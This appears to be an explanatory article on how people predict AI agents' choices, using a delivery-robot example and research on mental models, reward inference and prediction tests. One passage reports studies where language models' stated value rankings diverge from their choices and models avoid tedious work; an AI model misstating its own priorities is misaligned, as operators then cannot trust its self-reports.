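# Helping people predict an AI agent's choices by understanding its priorities

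## What an operator needs to know to predict an agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in a series of situations, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Its operator is the person who supervises it or relies on it. Operators seldom approve every action, but they have to predict what the agent will do in order to decide which jobs to hand over, when to watch and when to step in. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists "What will it do next?" among the questions that lead users to want an explanation of an AI system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) repeats a rule from research on human teams, that a machine working alongside people has to be predictable because coordination depends on it.

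An operator can easily predict an agent's choices while it repeats its past behavior, but prediction is hard in situations where the operator has never seen it act. The operator then needs some idea of the agent's priorities, meaning how much weight its choices give to some outcomes relative to others, such as speed relative to safety.

### How an agent chooses

Many of the controlled studies of this problem used agents trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which the agent acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses, described by a set of features. For a delivery robot, these might be its position, the number of people in a corridor and the length of each route. An action is one of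 the options available in that state. The reward function gives the score for taking a given action in a given state, and training pushes the agent to maximise the total score over the whole sequence of steps. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or, in some agents, to a set of probabilities over actions.

An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would often end up with less reward in total. Many agents therefore learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value. If its estimates are poor, it will choose poorly by the standard of its own reward function.

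Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a short route past people or a longer, empty one. Its reward function subtracts one point for each minute of travel and two points for each person it passes. The short route takes 10 minutes and the long one 14. With three people on the short route, its Q-value is −10 − 6 = −16 and the long route's is −14, so the robot takes the long route. With only one person there, the short route's Q-value is −12, so the robot takes that instead. Doubling both penalties would change neither choice, because only the ratio between them matters. With this ratio, the robot will travel up to two extra minutes to avoid passing one person.

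Real agents usually weigh more than two things. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses a very similar package-carrying robot, whose planner computed a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusion into private areas. A language model usually has no such formula to look up, and its "priorities" are a description of the pattern in its choices.

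### Mental models and trade-offs

An operator explains and predicts an agent's behavior using a mental model, an internal picture of how the agent works. The operator does not normally see the agent's Q-values. The idea of mental models is older than modern AI. Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, held that people form such models of the things they deal with, and that the models let them both explain and predict. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, add that people build these models through interaction, and that prior knowledge and expectations shape the result.

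Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems and found that use of the term "mental model" was fragmented. They discuss a distinction between functional models, which cover how a system behaves, and structural models, which cover how it works inside. An operator with a functional model of the delivery robot knows what trade-offs it will make, and can predict its choices without knowing whether a neural network or hand-written rules produce them.

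*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) makes the notion more exact by comparing two models. One is the agent's model of its task, which includes its objectives, the state of the world, and how actions change that state. The other is the human's belief about the agent's model. Where the two differ, the agent's behaviour can surprise the human, even if it is entirely sensible given the agent's model.

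Many of the surprises that matter to an operator come from trade-offs. If one option is better on every count, almost any mental model yields the right forecast. Forecasting is harder when the agent must give up some of one thing to get more of another. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, describe a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn and suddenly brakes to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well above efficiency would expect this, but one who doesn't may be frightened. Huang and colleagues argue that users need only a qualitative grasp of such trade-offs and don't have to be able to write down the reward function. This seems right when one option is clearly better given the agent's priorities, but too generous when the choice is close. For example, an operator who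 knows only that a delivery robot puts people above speed can't tell whether it will make a four-minute detour around three people.

People are also poor at noticing that an agent's priorities differ from the ones they have in mind. Sukkerd and colleagues gave 99 participants a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and asked whether a robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different prices, and the odds of a correct answer were about 0.36 times the odds when the prices matched. For a typical participant who saw only the plan and its estimated consequences, the published coefficients imply a correct answer about 68% of the time when the prices matched and about 44% when they differed, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were about equally confident in both cases. They were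 judging plans rather than predicting them, so the figures don't apply directly to prediction, but an operator who doesn't notice that a robot has different priorities has no reason to revise the next prediction.

### The empty corridor

Now suppose that the operator of the delivery robot does not know the penalty for passing people. Write *w* for the number of minutes the robot will spend to avoid passing one person. The robot takes the long route when

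*w* × (number of people on the short route) > extra minutes on the long route.

The operator can watch the robot and count the people, and wants to work out *w*.

If the corridor is empty, the left-hand side is zero for any *w*, and the robot takes the short route. A robot that would go ten minutes out of its way to avoid one person therefore behaves the same as one that would brush past a crowd. An operator might watch a thousand such deliveries, predict every one correctly, and know no more about *w* than at the start. This carries some danger, because a long run of correct predictions makes operators feel that they understand the robot.

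Each delivery past people gives the operator only a bound on *w*. If the robot makes a four-minute detour to avoid three people, *w* must be more than 4/3. If it later declines a four-minute detour around one person, *w* is at most 4. The operator can now predict that the robot will not make a six-minute detour around one person. The operator can't yet predict whether it would make a five-minute detour around two, because that depends on whether *w* exceeds 2.5.

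Huang and colleagues make the same point about cars. On a highway with no traffic nearby, a self-driving car keeps to its lane at the speed limit no matter how it weighs efficiency against distance from other vehicles. Passengers who mostly see this kind of driving will struggle to predict what the car will do in a tight merge.

More generally, even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that always takes the action it expects to be best, and whose expectations are accurate in the environment where people have observed it. In one example, the agent is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Hospitals then want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs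 two internal models of the world that both fit the existing records but disagree about the new patients. Under one model, treatment A gives a good result in four out of five cases and treatment B in one out of five. Under the other, A succeeds in two out of five and B in four out of five. The system will prescribe A or B depending on which model it has learned, and the old records can't show which one that is, however many there are.

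Past behaviour still narrows down what an agent might do in many cases. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out some action in a new environment. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new circumstance was already common in the old data. Their proof assumes a competent agent that optimises consistently, and dropping that assumption is unlikely to make the observer's task easier.

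### Behaviour, aims and perception

An operator can use a log of the robot's past deliveries to predict what it will do in similar corridors. Knowing the robot's aims, which here means knowing *w*, lets the operator also predict its choices in corridors it has never entered. People forecast in both ways, by recalling a similar case and by reasoning from the agent's aims.

Neither kind of knowledge covers what the agent can perceive. In many settings an agent receives only partial information about its state, which Saulières, following standard usage, calls an observation. The robot multiplies *w* by the number of people its sensors register, which may differ from the number in the corridor. Suppose *w* is 2, the detour adds four minutes, and three people are standing on the short route, but a glass door hides two of them from the sensors. An operator who knows *w* exactly will predict the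 long route (2 × 3 > 4), but the robot will take the short one (2 × 1 < 4). Worse, an operator who is still trying to learn *w* will wrongly conclude from this delivery that it is at most 4/3, because the sensors missed two people.

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, had 155 participants reason about what a robot could perceive in order to anticipate its behaviour, and concluded that people find this difficult. With software agents, operators often assume that the agent sees less than it does. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues mention a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to leave out. As a result, the user may send confidential data to an outside company.

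Explanations differ in how much of this knowledge they supply. A local explanation accounts for one decision. For example, the robot took the long route because there were three people in the corridor and the detour added only four minutes. A global explanation describes the agent's behaviour across situations. For example, the robot will accept up to two extra minutes for each person it can avoid. The local explanation is true and may satisfy an operator who wondered only about that delivery, but it fits every value of *w* above 4/3. The global explanation is plainly better for prediction, provided that someone can produce it. That is easy with two routes and one weight, but any short global statement about an agent with millions of possible states leaves things out. Several well-chosen local explanations may then serve the operator better than a vague general one.

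### Designed, revealed and stated priorities

An operator could learn the value of *w* in three ways. The designers could supply the number they wrote into the reward function, which is the robot's designed priority. The operator could estimate *w* from the robot's deliveries, which gives its revealed priority. If the robot has a chat interface, the operator could also ask it, and the answer would be its stated priority.

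The priorities an agent was given, the ones it acts on and the ones it states can all differ. Suppose the designers set *w* at 2, but crowded corridors were rare in training, so the robot's Q-values for them are poor and it behaves as though *w* were 1. Its chat interface, which runs on a separate language model, might say that the robot always keeps clear of people. If the robot faces three people and a four-minute detour, an operator who trusts either the specification or the chat will predict the long route, but the robot will take the short one.

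Researchers have measured gaps of this sort in language models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. When offered a shorter or a longer version of the same job, the models tended to pick the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The tendency was stronger in more capable models. Developers often reward models in training for doing tedious work, so the training objective does not easily account for this aversion, and Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent. This argument rests on how models are generally trained; they did not trace the aversion to its origin in any one model. Still, an operator who predicted these choices from the training objective alone would have been wrong.

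The contrast between stated and revealed preferences comes from economics and neighbouring fields. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), people often say they prefer one thing and choose another, partly because they tend to give idealised or socially desirable answers. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models for the same gap. They ranked 16 values, including privacy, care and truthfulness, by how often a model chose the action each value supported in written dilemmas. They also asked two of the models directly which values mattered more. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the stated and revealed rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, although it came first in the rankings based on their choices.

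These numbers need some care because the dilemmas were stories, and choosing an action in a story is weaker evidence than carrying it out. The size of the gap between a model's stated priorities and its choices also depends partly on the format of the questions. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), allowing neutral answers only to the abstract questions removed weak preferences from the stated ranking and substantially increased its agreement with the model's forced choices in concrete scenarios. When neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios as well, many models repeatedly answered "depends" or "equal", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. An operator can reasonably treat a model's account of its own priorities as a hypothesis and look for choices in which acting on those priorities would have required giving something up.

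## How people forecast from what they have seen

An operator who has watched an agent make some choices can forecast its next one in two ways. In similarity-based prediction, the operator recalls the past case most like the new one and expects the same action. In objective-based prediction, the operator works out what the agent is trying to achieve and predicts the action that would achieve it in the new situation. Both ideas come from psychology, and researchers have since used them to model how people predict AI agents.

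Suppose the operator has watched the delivery robot only twice. On the crowded delivery, three people stood on the short route, and the robot took the long route, which added three minutes. On the quiet delivery, one person stood on the short route, the long route would have added five minutes, and the robot took the short route.

### Prediction from similar cases

Case matching comes from exemplar theory, which holds that people classify a new item by comparing it with examples they remember. Medin and Schaffer (1978) made this idea precise in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. In their model, a new item brings similar stored examples to mind. For each feature, such as colour or size, a number between 0 and 1 expresses how alike the item and an example are, with 1 meaning that the person sees no difference. Multiplying these numbers gives their overall similarity. The probability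 that the person puts the item in a category is its total similarity to that category's examples divided by its total similarity to all the examples. In four experiments in which people sorted geometric shapes and schematic faces, this rule fitted their choices better than theories in which each feature contributes separately.

The same rule gives a forecast if the categories are the agent's actions. Suppose each difference of one person or one minute halves the similarity between two deliveries, and the robot now faces three people and a four-minute detour. The new delivery differs from the crowded one by one minute, so their similarity is 1/2. It differs from the quiet one by two people and one minute, so their similarity is 1/8. The operator should expect the long route with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/8) = 0.8. The calculation doesn't use any reason the robot might have for avoiding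 people.

Because the similarities multiply, one large difference can outweigh many resemblances. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but is not mistaken for one. Likewise, an operator who sees an empty corridor as a different kind of situation from an occupied one would put little weight on either past delivery when predicting what the robot will do in the empty corridor. Attention also matters, because an operator who never notices how many people are around will treat corridors that differ only in that respect as identical.

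With enough stored cases, this kind of matching can predict an agent well. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent to reach a target on a small grid while a predator guarded it. The agent learned to lure the predator out of the way by standing still at the right moment. The researchers recorded 500 games and stored 80% of the data in a simple program, describing each position by distances and angles to the target, the predator and the walls. To predict the move in a new position, the program averaged the agent's stored moves, giving more weight to those from similar positions. It predicted about 85% of the agent's moves in the remaining data without considering what the moves were for. But the test positions came from the same game as the stored ones, and no operator could remember hundreds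 of games in such detail.

Cases can also resemble each other in structure. Rabkina and Forbus, in *Analogical Reasoning for Intent Recognition and Action Prediction in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a program for a game in which three hunters can team up to catch a stag or go after a hare alone. The program described each scenario by relations, such as two hunters moving closer together. It retrieved the most similar of the other scenarios, matched up the characters, and predicted that what happened next in the old scenario would happen in the new one. It was right about 63% of later movements, compared with 33% for guessing. The test used only nine scenarios, but it shows that an observer can use one situation to forecast another that looks different on the surface.

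### Prediction from the agent's aims

Objective-based prediction assumes that agents act efficiently to get what they want. Liu and Spelke (2017) note that psychologists have long proposed this as a key principle of how people understand one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned the principle into a mathematical model. Inverse planning infers a goal from observed actions, reversing the usual process of planning which actions would achieve a goal.

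In this model, the observer begins with a set of goals that the agent might have and some idea of how likely each one is. For each goal, the observer works out how probable the agent's actions would be if it had that goal. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The observer makes a forecast by planning forward from the goals that remain likely. In the model, the agent usually, but not always, picks the best action, so one odd choice makes a goal less likely without ruling it out.

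The delivery robot's operator does not know *w*, the number of minutes the robot will spend to avoid passing one person. Suppose the operator thinks that *w* is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3, and that the robot takes the better route nine times out of ten. The robot then makes a five-minute detour around two people. Avoiding them is worth six minutes if *w* is 3, which makes the detour the better choice, but only three minutes if *w* is 1.5, which makes it a mistake. The detour is therefore nine times as probable if *w* is 3, and the operator's confidence in that value rises from 50% to 90%. In a corridor with one person and a two-minute detour, the detour is better only if *w* is 3, so the operator can forecast that the robot will take it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

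Baker and colleagues compared their model of goal inference with people's judgements of animated agents moving through simple mazes. Across three experiments, participants judged the agent's goal as it moved, judged it in retrospect, or predicted its future actions from goals they had inferred earlier. The results supported the view that people infer goals in an approximately rational way and can consider goals that change over time or include subgoals. The model assumes that the agent can see the whole maze, so it would need to be extended to cover a robot whose sensors miss two people behind a glass door.

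*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inverse planning to predict what an agent will do in new situations or when the constraints on it change. Even infants seem to make such predictions. In experiments that the 2009 paper reviews, infants of six to twelve months expected a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient path to its goal after its surroundings had changed.

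### When the two methods disagree

The two methods often give the same forecast. For example, the operator who has seen only the crowded and the quiet delivery might need to predict the robot's route when it faces four people and a three-minute detour. This looks much more like the crowded delivery, so case matching predicts the long route. Reasoning from aims predicts it too, because the crowded delivery shows that *w* is above 1. Avoiding four people is therefore worth more than four minutes to the robot, and the detour takes only three.

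Neither method gives a clear forecast for two people and a four-minute detour. This case differs from each of the known deliveries by one person and one minute, so it resembles them equally. The robot will take the long route only if *w* is above 2, and the operator knows only that *w* lies between 1 and 5. The forecast therefore depends on the operator's prior beliefs. Someone who considers every value in that range equally likely would put the chance of the long route at 75%, while someone who assumes that companies build delivery robots for speed would put it lower.

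The methods give different predictions for an empty corridor with a one-minute detour. There is nobody to avoid, so the robot should take the short route whatever the value of *w*. But if the operator plots people on one axis and minutes on the other, the crowded delivery lies about 3.6 units from the new case and the quiet one about 4.1, so an operator going by the nearest case would expect the long route. Adding up the differences instead of measuring in a straight line puts both deliveries five units away, which leaves the operator with no nearest case to go by.

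The mistake comes from the choice of features. If the operator compares corridors by the extra minutes a detour takes per person avoided, the crowded delivery has a value of one and the quiet one has a value of five. For an empty corridor the value is infinite, which makes it an extreme version of the quiet delivery, so the operator correctly expects the short route. The corridor with two people and a four-minute detour has a value of two, somewhat closer to the crowded delivery. But an operator who knows to compare corridors this way already understands most of the robot's priorities.

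Objective-based prediction fails in other circumstances, because it depends on the agent being reasonably competent at pursuing its aims. Suppose poor Q-values make the robot take a detour around the same empty corridor every morning. An operator who remembers yesterday's route will predict the detour, but one who reasons from the robot's aims will wrongly expect it to use the corridor.

### Which method people use

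In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested which method people use to predict an agent's actions when nobody tells them how. They recruited 147 people online and showed each a policy summary, a small set of situations with the agent's action in each. Participants practised on three predictions, predicted the agent's action in nine more situations, and then described how they had decided.

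Some participants predicted the choices of an agent that treated simulated HIV patients with drug A, drug B, both or neither. They saw each patient's condition as six coloured bars, and the researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood tests. The others predicted the choices of an agent on a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour carried a different reward. At each step, the agent could move up, down, left or right, or stop.

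Within each task, participants saw one of two kinds of summary. An algorithm picked the examples for one kind to help people who match cases, and for the other to help people who infer the agent's rewards. The case-matching summaries showed separate situations, while the reward summaries showed short sequences so that people could see where the agent was heading.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching cases. One wrote, "Tried to match to a similar patient on the left". Only one participant described anything like inferring what the treatments were meant to achieve. Average accuracy was 0.45 with the summaries built for case matching and 0.33 with those built for inferring rewards. Guessing would give 0.25. The two kinds of summary differed in both their examples and how they presented them, so it's hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap in accuracy.

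The gridworld results were more mixed. 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described matching cases, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Participants who inferred a goal averaged 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those who matched cases and 0.2 for guessing. Most of those who inferred a goal noticed that the agent headed for blue tiles. The kind of summary made no significant difference, either overall (0.38 and 0.37) or among participants who inferred a goal.

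The gap between 0.66 and 0.27 is large, but it comes from groups of 20 and 11 people, and the researchers did not assign anyone to a method. People who found the task easy may have been more likely both to spot the goal and to predict well. Still, the gap is consistent with the task, in which the agent's destination mattered far more than what it had done on other tiles of the same colour.

Few people inferred an aim in the HIV task. Lage and colleagues had expected this to be harder there because it is difficult to see how each drug changes a patient's condition. They also suggest that people fall back on case matching in unfamiliar domains. Both explanations are plausible. To predict from an aim, a person has to know what the agent is trying to achieve and which action would achieve it. It is obvious what moving left does on a grid, but participants in the HIV task didn't know what the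 drugs did or even whether a tall bar was good. Many operators of specialised agents may be in a similar position.

People also compared the wrong features. According to the gridworld instructions, the agent navigated only by tile colour, yet some participants thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. Others followed the direction of most nearby arrows, or assumed the agent would do the same thing on every tile of a given colour. One looked at the colours of the arrows, which only showed the sequence each arrow belonged to. A few avoided crossing paths already drawn on the grid, although the agent was free to cross them.

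In the HIV task, some participants compared the heights of individual bars, while others compared the overall shape of the chart, and one looked for an "inverse parabola". That shape depends on the order in which the researchers drew the bars, so it could change even if the patient did not. Lage and colleagues think that such features partly explain why people did worse than computer programs using the same two methods. On the same test questions, programs given the summary designed for them scored 0.67 to 0.78 in the HIV task and 0.78 to 1 in the gridworld.

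The case-matching program scored 0.78 in the gridworld, while the people who matched cases there scored 0.27. The researchers had given the program the colours of the neighbouring tiles as well as the agent's own tile, so it could partly account for how a nearby reward attracted the agent. As with the minutes per person in the robot's corridors, case matching can do well when the features reflect what the agent cares about, but people don't reliably find those features by themselves.

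The two methods can also work together. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) had 198 people watch 20 episodes of an agent that preferred one of four coloured objects on a grid. Participants then predicted the agent's first step and final object on six new grids. Their predictions were worse when the preferred object was much farther away than a less valuable one. In simulations, the agents more often went for an object they didn't prefer on such grids, so an observer who had correctly worked out the preference could still predict the wrong choice.

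Nguyen and Gonzalez compared these predictions with those of a computer model that stores past episodes, infers the preferred object from them and works out a route to it. The model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any level of difficulty. This is only weak evidence that people reason in the same way, because the model had 500 episodes to learn from and a non-significant difference doesn't establish a match. Participants' scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts and perspectives did not correlate with their accuracy in predicting the agent.

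### The reasons people give

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict which object an agent would attack at each of 14 points in a simple strategy game, and to write a reason for each prediction. After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. Some also saw a saliency map (which marks the parts of the input that most affected the agent's decision), a set of bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each option, or both. The researchers sorted the reasons into six kinds.

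| Reason for the prediction | What the participant did | Average uses per person, by group |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | Cited something on the screen, such as a fort's health | 9.1 to 11.6 |
| Earlier actions | Recalled what the agent had done before | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Earlier explanations | Recalled something from a previous explanation | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Next explanation | Imagined what the coming explanation would look like | 1.0 to 3.5 |
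| Own choice | Said what they would do in the agent's place | 0 to 0.4 |
| Randomness | Called the agent random or its choices baseless | 0 to 0.06 |

On average, participants explicitly recalled the agent's earlier actions less than twice in 14 predictions, but they may have relied on them more often. A participant who wrote that a fort was at half health may have remembered the agent attacking weakened forts, or may have thought that attacking one would serve the agent's aims. Reasons like this were the most common, and they reveal little about how participants made their predictions.

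The participants who imagined the next explanation were mostly those who saw the reward bars. Those who saw only the bars did this 3.5 times on average, compared with 1.0 for those who saw only saliency maps. For example, one participant predicted an attack on an object because it would "provide the most damage rewards". Imagining the next explanation is close to objective-based prediction, but the two groups that saw reward bars had the highest accuracy at only five of the 14 decisions. The group that saw only saliency maps, whose members mostly relied on the current situation, also had the highest accuracy at five.

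Attention may be part of the problem. Participants who saw only the reward bars cited the current situation significantly less often than the other groups. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants may have spent too much of their limited time looking at the bars, which were in a different part of the screen from the game.

A more basic difficulty is that imagining an explanation can't teach people an agent's priorities, though it can help them apply what they already know about those priorities. To imagine the bars correctly, a participant has to know how much reward the agent expects from each option in the new situation, and anyone who knew that could already predict the action. Likewise, an operator might imagine the robot explaining that "the detour was worth it to avoid two people", but that explanation is only as accurate as the operator's estimate of *w*.

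### Projecting one's own goals and reasoning

Very few of these participants said they were predicting what they would do themselves, but people can project their own goals onto an agent without saying so. When Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent worked, some wrongly wrote that it tried to preserve its own tank. A human player would usually want to stay alive, but this agent was maximising its score and would sometimes sacrifice its tank at the end of a game.

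In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how people interpret the behaviour of agents that are learning. In the first experiment, nine people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice, and said aloud what they thought was happening. Their comments fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety.

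The agent in these videos looked human, and the interviewers asked what was happening in its "brain", which may have encouraged people to treat it as a person. In the second experiment, 34 participants watched machines that looked less human: a cleaning robot learning to find its way around a room and a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine across a table. A briefing explained each robot's objectives and rewards. The arm's reward depended on distance, with a large bonus for getting the box to its target. Some participants still thought the arm was trying to deliver the box safely for the patient.

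Participants projected ways of thinking as well as goals. One said that the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants to learn where the obstacles were. The robot actually used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state and involves no such plan. This difference could matter for prediction. If somebody moved a vase, a person who had mapped the room would walk around it, but the robot would probably keep to its old route until it had broken the vase often enough to change its estimates.

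Hilpert and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what the robots would do next, so their experiments can't show how often projection leads to wrong forecasts. Although participants were wrong about some things, their ratings of how much each robot had learned followed its actual progress fairly well.

Projection can affect both methods of prediction. In case matching, it influences which features seem worth comparing. In objective-based prediction, it supplies the operator's initial beliefs about what the agent wants, which matter most when the agent's behaviour is consistent with several aims. For example, the two known deliveries don't show whether the robot will pass two people or take a four-minute detour. An operator who dislikes squeezing past strangers will probably expect the long route, and one who is always in a hurry will probably expect the short one.

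This isn't an unreasonable first guess. People usually build agents to serve human purposes, so an agent's priorities will often overlap with its operator's. But people can keep making this guess even after a great deal of observation, because deliveries through empty corridors never test it.

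## Testing whether an operator can predict the agent

An operator who has misjudged an agent's priorities may not find out until the agent does something unexpected. A forward prediction test can catch the mistake earlier. The researcher describes situations whose outcomes the operator has not seen, asks the operator to predict what the agent will do in each, and compares the predictions with what the agent does.

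Researchers should build this test before they choose an explanation. A team that has already chosen one will be tempted to ask questions that the explanation helps operators answer, and those may have little to do with the operator's job.

### What to ask

The most direct test is to ask operators what the agent will do next, such as which route a delivery robot will take if there are three people on the short route and the long one adds four minutes. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such questions are easy to score and suit almost any environment. However, people can sometimes guess the answer, and a single action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach a goal.

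Asking people to pick the agent's path from several options tests their predictions over a longer stretch of behaviour. The result depends heavily on the wrong options, because anyone can find the right route if the other three are absurd. If each route is best for a different value of *w*, the number of minutes the robot will spend to avoid passing one person, a wrong choice also shows what the operator believes about *w*.

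A researcher can also ask the operator about the priorities directly, for instance by naming two and asking which matters more to the agent. Correct answers show that the operator knows the order of the priorities. They don't show whether the operator knows how much more one matters than another, which close choices depend on.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, instead tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions, such as one for eating dots and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Someone who can identify an agent's long-term goal may still be unable to predict its next move.

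Finally, operators can describe in their own words how the agent decides, which can reveal that they are predicting well for the wrong reasons. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The class depended on whether the curve had a peak or a valley at a particular place, and a coloured overlay marked roughly where to look. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. Even among the 51 people whose overlays were always in the right place, only 14 described the right pattern. But people may know more than they can put into words, so a poor description doesn't prove that an operator will predict badly.

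Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, and asking for a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction. If there is time for only one task, predicting the agent's actions seems best, because that is what the operator will have to do.

### Choosing the situations

Some early tests used the same examples to explain a model and to test people's understanding of it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) identified three such studies and used separate examples for explaining and testing in their own study. They tested whether people could predict the outputs of two classifiers, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

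New situations are not enough if every plausible set of priorities leads to the same action in them, as in an empty corridor. The useful cases are those where different values of *w* give different routes. The robot takes the long route when *w* is greater than the extra minutes divided by the number of people, so a researcher who wants to distinguish values between 1 and 5 could ask about:

- two people and a four-minute detour, where the route changes at *w* = 2
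- one person and a three-minute detour, where it changes at *w* = 3
- two people and an eight-minute detour, where it changes at *w* = 4.

An operator who predicts the long route in the first case and the short route in the other two is treating *w* as between 2 and 3. If *w* is 4.5, the operator underestimates how far the robot will go to avoid people.

The test also has to prevent operators from scoring well through simple habits. If the robot takes the short route on 90% of the test deliveries, an operator who always predicts the short route will score 90%. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications so that people couldn't succeed by judging the reviews for themselves. A test for an agent should likewise include situations where the agent does something most people wouldn't. Otherwise, operators who project their own priorities onto the agent will appear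 to understand it.

Such a test is deliberately harder than ordinary work. To estimate how often operators will predict the agent correctly in ordinary work, a researcher can draw a second set of situations at random from the agent's normal operation and report the two scores separately.

### Chance, comparison groups and practice

Guessing evenly among four options gives 25% accuracy, which is a useful floor, but people rarely guess evenly. One explanation that Towers and colleagues tested was a sentence describing the agent's next action. With it, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" for 36% of all questions with this explanation, whatever the agent's real goal, so much of their success may have come from a preference for that answer.

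A group that sees no explanations would reveal such preferences, and Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one in any study. This group should see the same examples of behaviour as everyone else, or the comparison will mix the effect of the explanations with the effect of seeing more of the agent.

Hase and Bansal used a before-and-after design. Participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the classifier's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases. Comparing people with themselves controls for differences in ability, which matters in a small study. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but it could also come from studying the examples twice and having already thought about the test cases.

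One remedy is for two groups to take both tests, with only one group receiving explanations in between. If accuracy rises from 50% to 65% in the group with explanations and from 50% to 57% in the other, practice accounts for seven points of the first group's 15-point gain and the explanations for eight.

Small studies can easily miss an effect of that size. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students and found clear improvements in very few cases. The largest was about 11 percentage points on the income task, with LIME, which estimates how much each feature pushed the classifier towards its answer. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points, so the other explanations may have helped too. Baer and colleagues had about 50 people in each group but could not tell whether moving the overlays slightly out of place made a difference. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower,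 but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so they call the result inconclusive.

### How large is the gain?

Suppose each question offers four routes and explanations raise people's accuracy from 50% to 65%. Accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers falls by 30%, from 50% to 35%.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess evenly on the rest, then

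accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

On this simple model, people who score 50% know a third of the answers, and people who score 65% know about 53%, so the explanations raised real knowledge by 20 percentage points.

The apparent gain shrinks if the researcher adds questions that everyone gets right, such as ones about empty corridors.

| Questions | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Gain | Errors removed |
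|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hard | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 points | 30% |
| 20 hard, 20 easy | 30 of 40 (75%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 7.5 points | 30% |
| 20 hard, 60 easy | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 73 of 80 (91.3%) | 3.8 points | 30% |

The operators learned the same amount in every row. The share of errors removed stays constant because nobody misses an easy question, but it is unreliable when there are few errors. Going from two errors to one is a 50% reduction and could easily be luck. It is best to report the accuracy without explanations, the gain in points, and the results on the hard questions separately. Studies of language models face the same problem. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how much explanations improve accuracy, and that gain may be close to zero if people already predict well without them.

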